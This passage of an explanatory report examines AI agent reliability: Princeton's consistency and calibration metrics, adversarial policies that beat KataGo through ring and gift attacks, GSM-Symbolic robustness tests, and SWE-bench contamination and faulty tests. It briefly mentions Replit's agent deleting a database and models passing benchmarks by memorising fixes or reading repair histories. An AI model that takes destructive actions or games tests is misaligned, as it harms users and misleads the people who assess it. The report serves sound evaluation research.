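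Some of this loss may come from the paraphrases. GPT-4o was supposed to preserve the meaning, but one paraphrase printed in the paper makes the task easier by naming France and Paris, which the original question left the agent to work out. A paraphrase that left out a detail would make the task harder, and the agent would look more fragile than it is.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can be perfectly calibrated, with stated confidence that matches its success rate, and still not help users identify its failures. If it completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, users can't tell from its confidence which 30% went wrong.

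Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The score is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen task it completed than about a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means the agent was more confident about every task it completed than about any task it failed, while random guessing would give 0.5. A company needs good discrimination if it wants to send doubtful cases to its staff.

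Calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, and newer models generally do much better than older ones. Scores for discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures, range only from 0.54 to 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' confidence on τ-bench was unrelated to whether they had succeeded. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to discriminate there. Most agents showed some ability on GAIA, but newer models were no better than older ones, and some were worse. These results support Hossenfelder's second premise, that nobody can tell when the output will be wrong, because even the agents' own confidence was a poor guide.

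Asking an agent how confident it is is a crude method, and others might work better. A developer could examine the probabilities inside the model or train a second model to predict failures. The team chose the simple method because most customers of commercial AI companies can't see inside the model and don't have suitable training data.

### Safety and change over time

Agents now break rules less often. The share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule ranges from 67% to 99%, and the most capable recent models are near the top. On τ-bench, the most frequent violations were financial errors, such as refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged whether an agent had broken a rule and how serious the violation was, so its errors affect these figures.

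Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. They found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The figures below show how the results changed within two lines of Google models. They are averages over the two benchmarks, taken from Princeton University's dashboard.

| Model and release date | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Accuracy kept after paraphrase |
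|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 90% |

In the Pro line, the share of failed tasks fell by about 45%, while overall reliability rose only a fifth of the way to a perfect score, which fits the team's conclusion. The Flash line fits it less well, because its reliability rose 44% of the way in 13 months. Discrimination got worse in both lines.

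Accuracy and reliability are also harder to compare because their scores cover different ranges. Across the 15 agents, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even a very weak agent gets a fairly high reliability score, which leaves less room for improvement, so a flatter line on a chart of reliability is partly a result of how the team built the score.

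### Systematic and random errors

Repeated runs can also show how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how extremely capable models would fail. Such a model might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They split errors into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes from run to run, and call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

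The two customer-service agents show how such a split works. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure error as the squared distance from 1. On a task with success rate p, the average error is 1 − p, which divides into

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where the first term is bias and the second is variance. For the erratic agent, the error of 0.4 consists of 0.16 bias and 0.24 variance, so 60% of it is random. The steady agent's error is also 0.4 on average, but it comes entirely from tasks that the agent always fails, so none of it is random.

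Hägele and colleagues found that, in all the tasks and leading models they measured, a larger share of errors was random when models spent longer reasoning and acting. This may help explain why models succeed less often on longer tasks, a decline METR has measured through its time horizons. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and the researchers concluded that making models larger was unlikely to remove the random errors.

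The random share of an agent's errors can grow even as its total errors fall. Suppose developers fix most of an agent's systematic errors, so that it fails on 15% of its tasks instead of 50%. If random errors stay at 10% of tasks, their share of all errors rises from a fifth to two thirds.

Random errors are also sometimes easier to reduce. Suppose the erratic agent decides whether a customer qualifies for a refund, and is right 60% of the time. If its owner runs it five times and takes the majority answer, accuracy rises to 68%, and with 101 runs it rises to about 98%. The steady agent would gain nothing, since every run gives the same answer. Voting works only if the owner can collect the answers before the agent acts, so it would not have helped after Replit's agent had deleted the database.

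### Whether more capability would be enough

Until agents are perfect, reliability has to be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that more capable models would make separate measures unnecessary if they reached perfect accuracy. An agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. But they say current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and they expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

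Toloka, a company that supplies data to AI developers, tested 18 models on routine business tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 52% of the tasks in each of five runs. This is only minor support for the claim that agents are still far from perfect, because Toloka may benefit commercially from showing such weaknesses.

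The objection still has some merit, because the way some of the Princeton metrics are defined makes them rise with accuracy. An agent with average accuracy a cannot have a true outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². At 60% accuracy the minimum is 0.04, and the erratic agent is as inconsistent as an agent with that accuracy can be. The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. In the study, the four most accurate agents also had the four highest scores for outcome consistency.

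Higher accuracy can also raise the predictability score by itself. The score is a Brier score, which the team calculates as 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reported its average accuracy as its confidence would score 0.75 at Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy and 0.84 at Gemini 3.5 Flash's, even if it couldn't tell its successes from its failures. The two models scored 0.62 and 0.81, so higher accuracy alone would account for about half of the improvement.

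Whether accuracy alone is enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. An agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day with 99% accuracy makes about ten mistakes a day. The shop in the earlier example breaks even at a 4% failure rate, so it could accept those mistakes without knowing which requests went wrong. A hospital using an agent to set drug doses could not accept mistakes it was unable to identify. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a concern.

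They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level, but acknowledge they could be wrong. If the trend in their first set of results continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. But they expect progress to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their experiments do not test this guess.

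### Limits of the study

The results cover two benchmarks, and an agent's behaviour can differ greatly between them. GPT-5.5 has a consistency score of 0.84 on one and 0.61 on the other, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. The team also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) per benchmark, so a company with different software might get different results from the same model. The temperature setting may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in use, since developers sometimes need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy. The team did not test deliberate attacks such as prompt injection.

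Rabanser and colleagues also point out that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be perfectly consistent but of little use. A person reviewing an agent's work can catch many of its mistakes, which is one reason programmers use coding assistants that are not very reliable. The researchers advise companies to run their own tests on their own tasks and to set minimum scores before letting an agent work unsupervised.

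Five runs are too few to show that an agent is dependable, though they can show that it is inconsistent. An agent that completes a task five times out of five could still have a true failure rate as high as 45% on that task, at the 95% confidence level.

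## Small changes in the input: Go programs and reworded arithmetic problems

Running one task many times doesn't show how an AI system would handle a slightly different version of it. A system is brittle if its performance falls sharply after a change in the input that should not matter. The agents in the Princeton study lost accuracy even when the rewording only imitated casual typing. A tester who searches for damaging changes can find much worse failures, even in a system that almost never fails in ordinary use.

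### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model fail. The best-known ones are photographs. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich.

A simplified classifier shows how such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose it takes 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If the total is positive it answers "cat", and otherwise "dog". Moving every pixel up or down by 0.01 at random typically shifts the total by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight and lower all the others. Each pixel then adds 0.0001, and the total shifts by

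100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10

which is more than 300 times as much. A tester who added random noise to the pictures would conclude that the classifier was stable. Real networks are more complicated, but they also have a great many inputs, and an attacker can make small changes to all of them add up.

Image classifiers also make many ordinary mistakes, so this weakness might disappear once a system becomes good enough at its job. The board game Go allows a test of this, because Go programs are far better than any human player.

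### How an attacker beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The program then searches possible continuations, and each step of the search counts as one "visit".

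In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which they chose because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its parameters.

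The researchers' first attacker exploited the scoring rules for computer Go, which give no points for territory that contains enemy stones. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead. When they stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

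When they trained a new attacker against the repaired program, the attacker found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe and does not rescue it in time. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates that it has a better than 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

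This attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without lookahead. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original version at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More lookahead helped KataGo, but even at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

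The attacker loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its trick. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, studied records of its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat almost any opponent. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

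Professionals and enthusiasts had been practising with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. This weakens the argument that a good track record can replace a theory, as it did for aspirin, because KataGo's excellent record covered only the kinds of game that people had thought to play.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move.

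In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They first tested later versions of KataGo, which had much more of the same training on ring positions. Then, in each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and it reached the level of top human players.

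New attackers beat all three defences:

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
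| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The new "gift" attack exploited a different kind of mistake, which KataGo's training against rings had not prevented. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevented it from recapturing in time.

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds most of the time, so defending against a known attack is fairly easy. But it kept losing to new variations on the ring, while a person who has learned to handle one ring has little trouble with the others.

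Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never get into the positions that would expose them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust. In their arms race, however, finding the attacks used 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

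Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. But the experiments show that a system can be far better than any human on average and still make mistakes that a beginner could learn to avoid.

### Changing the names and numbers in arithmetic problems

A brittle model can also fail when nobody is attacking it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in school arithmetic. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in the blanks to make 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in all, and gave them to 25 language models.

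They also made harder versions of the problems with one or two extra steps, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one problem with such a remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

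| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The small models, Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 9B, lost far more accuracy than OpenAI's models when the questions became longer. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically. They also suggested contamination as a possible cause of the drops.

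### Statistical objections

Much of the debate is about the second column of scores, where the drops are small. A score based on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model gets 85 of 100 right, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, well above Phi-3-mini's drop of 4.3 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original questions as exact and tested whether the 50 new scores differed from it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) used their paper as a case study in weak statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, arguing that a proper test has to allow for chance in both sets of scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions.

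They had also found it striking that a model's score varied so much between the 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But if a model has a 79% chance of getting each question right, chance alone gives its scores a standard deviation of

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) ≈ 4.1 points

and Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0.

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a model that understood a question should have no such chance variation. If it can solve a problem about Oliver, it should solve the same problem about Sophie every time. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed to do this, even when only the names changed. Their reply is a good one if the concern is reliability, because a trivial change can turn a right answer into a wrong one. But the result does not show that models do worse on the new questions on average, and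 people also make occasional mistakes on easy problems.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. They found a significant change in only eight. The new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and once they accounted for this, four of those eight results were no longer significant. One model, phi-2, no longer showed a drop when it wrote a short program and a computer did the sums, so its problem was probably arithmetic.

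There may be a real drop even when a result is not significant, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. Długosz and colleagues argue that researchers should not count arithmetic slips as failures of reasoning. The distinction matters for the debate about whether models reason, but a shop that uses a model to add up invoices gets the wrong total from either kind of error.

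### Newer models and irrelevant remarks

These objections do not explain the last column, where even the best model lost more than 15 points. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones for the rerun. At first the scores fell about as much as in the original study.

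Many of the remarks, however, were ambiguous. One basketball question included a remark that officials had later reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, which could change his total. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 remarks to be irrelevant. On those questions the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. The post concludes that the models had reasonably assumed the extra information was there for a purpose.

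GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the rerun used the version that was current when the Apple paper came out, so progress in AI cannot explain why its drop nearly vanished on the filtered questions. But a language model did the filtering, and it may have removed the questions that language models tend to misread. A second model, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the questions, compared with the first model's 12%, so it is unclear which questions belong in the filtered set, although the drops stayed insignificant with its selection too. With 117 questions, a real loss of a few points could also go unnoticed.

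The evidence no longer supports the claim that irrelevant remarks severely reduce the leading models' accuracy on school arithmetic. It does not show that these models are robust on other tasks, and models have also lost accuracy on altered medical exam questions. Customers often write ambiguous messages as well. A shop would want its assistant to ask what the customer meant, but a benchmark that accepts only a single number as the answer does not test whether a model would ask.

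### A theorem about stable networks

KataGo's developers could not find a version without the weakness, and one may not exist. Even if it does, it may be impossible to compute. A neural network is stable if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) proves that for some problems an accurate and stable network exists, but no algorithm can compute it, even with more data or faster computers.

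A toy problem shows how this can happen. A shopper wants to buy a kilogram of flour as cheaply as possible from two shops, and an algorithm has to calculate how much to buy from each. It reads the two prices digit by digit. If one shop is cheaper, the only right answer is to buy all the flour there. If the prices are equal, any split is right.

Suppose both prices begin 1.000000. The algorithm must eventually stop reading digits and answer. If it outputs "buy everything at A", the next digit of A's price might be a 1, which would make B cheaper and the answer wrong. Any other answer is wrong if the 1 is in B's price instead. So no algorithm is right for every pair of prices. Each pair still has a right answer, and a trivial network that always outputs that answer is perfectly stable.

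The theorem concerns more realistic tasks in scientific computing, such as reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements, where a computer also has only approximate data. The required accuracy matters. An earlier version of the paper, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, describes problems where no algorithm can reliably produce a network correct to, say, three digits. For the same problems, an algorithm can reach two digits only with unlimited training data, but can reach one digit with a small amount.

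The result means that no algorithm succeeds on every problem in the class, but one may still succeed on most of them, or on the ones that come up in practice. In a plain-language account, *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*, the mathematicians stress that "not all AI is inherently flawed". They also constructed networks for magnetic resonance imaging that are provably accurate and stable under suitable assumptions. According to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), one assumption is that the image has a particular kind of simple structure.

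The theorem is about finding a good network, so it also doesn't show that any particular chatbot or Go program is unstable, and a tester who already has a network can still examine it. A related paper, *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), comes closer to the school-bus example. It proves that for many simple classification problems, training a common kind of network whose size and layout are fixed in advance gives a result that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though an accurate and stable network exists. But an unstable classifier may be vulnerable to small changes on only a few inputs, which users may rarely encounter.

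Hossenfelder calls some of AI's problems fundamentally unsolvable. These theorems support that description for certain mathematical tasks, but not for AI in general.

### Worst-case and average performance

A system's average failure rate is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all inputs, where P(x) is the share of uses in which input x comes up and f(x) is the chance that the system fails on it. The worst case is the largest value of f(x). An input that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the average, even if the system always fails on it. Random testing estimates the average, which is why KataGo could look nearly unbeatable.

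As with prompt injection, an attacker can make the bad inputs common. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of ordinary uses and on 97% of attacks. If one use in 100 is an attack, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 97% ≈ 1.07%

or about ten times the rate that ordinary testing would suggest.

Average performance is the right measure when nobody gains from a failure and each failure does little harm, as with automatic subtitles. KataGo is still an excellent practice partner, because a player who wants to improve has no reason to build the rings that beat it. Spam filters and fraud detectors need good worst-case performance, because spammers and thieves look for whatever gets through. Some systems that nobody attacks need it too. If a scanner's software can invent or erase a tumour in a rare kind of image, that kind of image will turn up in enough scans, and the error can harm the patient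 however good the software's average is.

Testers usually cannot find the true worst case because there are far too many possible inputs. Go alone has about 10^172 positions. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring how much computing power it takes to find a successful attack. Against KataGo after nine rounds of defence, an attacker won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 days of computing on one graphics chip. If such a chip rents for a dollar an hour, that is $12,000, which is a lot to spend on winning at Go but very little if a similar attack could empty bank accounts. Only the first attacker has to pay this, because others can copy the attack, as Pelrine did from game records.

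## SWE-bench: how a coding benchmark stopped measuring coding ability

Computer code is harder to check than a game of Go or a school arithmetic problem, because many different changes can fix the same bug and some of them cause new ones. SWE-bench, a widely used AI coding benchmark, relies on automatic tests that people wrote for another purpose. Its scores rose from 2% to 97% in under three years. OpenAI stopped reporting its models' results before scores reached 97%, because some of the tests rejected correct code and the models had seen some of the answers.

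### From a bug report to a score

Many programmers share their code on the website GitHub, where each project's files form a repository. A user who finds a bug describes it in an "issue". Someone then submits a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. A careful programmer includes unit tests, short programs that run part of the code and check the result.

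In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this material into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

One task comes from SymPy, a code library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). According to the error message, the code had used a variable before giving it a value. The model receives this report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. It has to find the function, work out why the variable has no value for this expression, and edit the code. Its answer is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

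The scoring software applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. One of them calls kernS on the same expression and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). Other tests passed before the patch and must still pass, which helps show that it has not broken anything else. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of these. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

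### The human-checked version

The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had to write each patch from files picked by a simple search program, which often missed every file that needed editing. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, its score rose to 4.8%.

By August 2024, the best agents solved 20% of the tasks. OpenAI suspected that some of the remaining tasks were impossible. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how it hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which any of them found a serious fault. In one discarded task, an issue reported that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored a certain setting. The hidden test passed only if the code displayed a warning in the exact words the maintainers had chosen in a later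 discussion, which the model could not see.

OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. These two figures also give a rough estimate of its success on the discarded tasks. If that rate is x, then

0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × x = 16%

and x is about 8%. Some of the discarded tasks were therefore possible, and OpenAI accepted that its strict filter would remove good tasks along with bad ones. The higher score was not just a result of choosing easier tasks, because models also did better on Verified when OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty.

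Verified became the standard version, and scores on it kept rising. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026. The *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have so little room to improve.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

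Before those last jumps, progress had slowed. The best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were the cause. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers examined the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

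They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one issue asked that a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests tried to load a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the issue did not ask for. One SymPy pull request fixed three bugs and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

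OpenAI's audit found faults in about 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI examined. It chose those because its o3 model had trouble with them, and faulty tests cause such trouble, so the group contains an unusually large share of faulty tasks. The 16.4% is a minimum, because the engineers did not examine the other 362 tasks. Few of those tasks probably have tests that reject good solutions, since o3 passed them consistently, but some could have tests that accept bad ones.

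Brand and Denain (2025) gave a lower estimate in an earlier review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole set was invalid. They also looked at tasks that systems had failed, but with fewer reviewers and a smaller sample.

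OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it solved 485 tasks, including at least 67 of the 82. Either many of these tasks were easier than OpenAI's engineers thought, or the model had information that the issue did not contain.

### Models that had seen the answers

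SWE-bench uses public code, which AI companies also use to train their models, so a model may have been trained on both the bug report and the repair. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new option called edit_only in the web framework Django, although this requirement was not in the bug report. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added an option of that name in about version 4.1.

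OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified, trying different prompts over 15 turns. All three showed signs of having seen some of the tasks:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for a Django bug after seeing a short piece of the task description.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another repair and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.
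- Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and reproduced details of both the description and the repair.

GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no count, so it is unclear how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered.

Contamination and faulty tests made each other worse. A good programmer who has never seen the Django repair has little chance of guessing the name edit_only, while a model that has memorized the repair can pass. Once models had solved most of the fair tasks, much of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks like this one. A model that scored 80% might therefore differ from one that scored 75% mainly in what it had memorized.

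Anthropic disputes that memorisation explains its own models' progress. According to *Section 6*, a set of notes on the report that Anthropic released with Claude Mythos Preview, the model's gains remained after the company removed tasks that models seemed to have memorised. The notes' page on *SWE-bench* explains that a Claude model estimated how likely each patch was to have come from memory. Anthropic removed a task from every model's score if any model's patch looked suspicious. This is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview was not just reproducing memorised patches. But the check looked for copied code and comments, so it might miss a model that remembered only a function's name and wrote the rest itself.

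A model can also find the answer during the test. Programmers use software called Git to record every change to a project, and a careless tester may give the model a copy that includes later changes. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench by reading the repairs in this record. When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it deletes the later history and blocks internet access, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

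### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. The accompanying paper, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), promised harder and more varied tasks and code that models had not seen. Within eight months, the leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

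OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of these tasks, AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, so OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% describes the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% figure from February. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

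Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Lenient tests do not fully explain how models reached 80.3%. That score means solving about 587 tasks, but the agents judged only 531 sound, so at least 56 of the solved tasks must have been broken. The agents found only about 30 tasks with lenient tests, so models must have passed some of the others by guessing what the hidden tests required or by already knowing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

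OpenAI has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells coding models, and discrediting a benchmark could help it if its competitors score well there. But it also helped create Verified and had recommended Pro, so both audits exposed its own mistakes. Anyone can check its examples, since the issues and tests are public. A separate audit in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15% to 24% of Pro's tasks were unsolvable. This is less than 30%, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass. Without those, OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the post's range.

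### What maintainers thought of the patches

A patch can pass every test even though no maintainer would accept it. It might fix the reported case but not a similar one, or break a part of the program that has no tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. It first had its own staff review one model's work on 18 tasks. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it hired four maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest.

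The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They said whether they would merge each one and, if not, why.

The reviewers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, although maintainers had merged all of them in real life. To allow for disagreements about style and changes in standards over the years, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks would score 50%. Even after this correction, the scores based on reviewers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's, and reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. Without the correction,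 the gap was 35 points.

The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. METR left this uncertainty out of its error bars. Including it would change the gap by about six points in either direction but would not remove it.

Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch did not fix the bug or broke other code. A company that wants a quick repair might accept a clumsy patch, but not one that leaves the bug in place.

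METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they usually run, and some may have recognised the human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task. This may be consistent with OpenAI's finding that many of the hard tasks had unfair tests, because a patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair, and a maintainer might reject clumsy code that OpenAI's engineers would count as correct. With only 27 tasks, the true share of tasks where the tests rejected a valid patch could also be as high as about 16%, at the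 95% confidence level.

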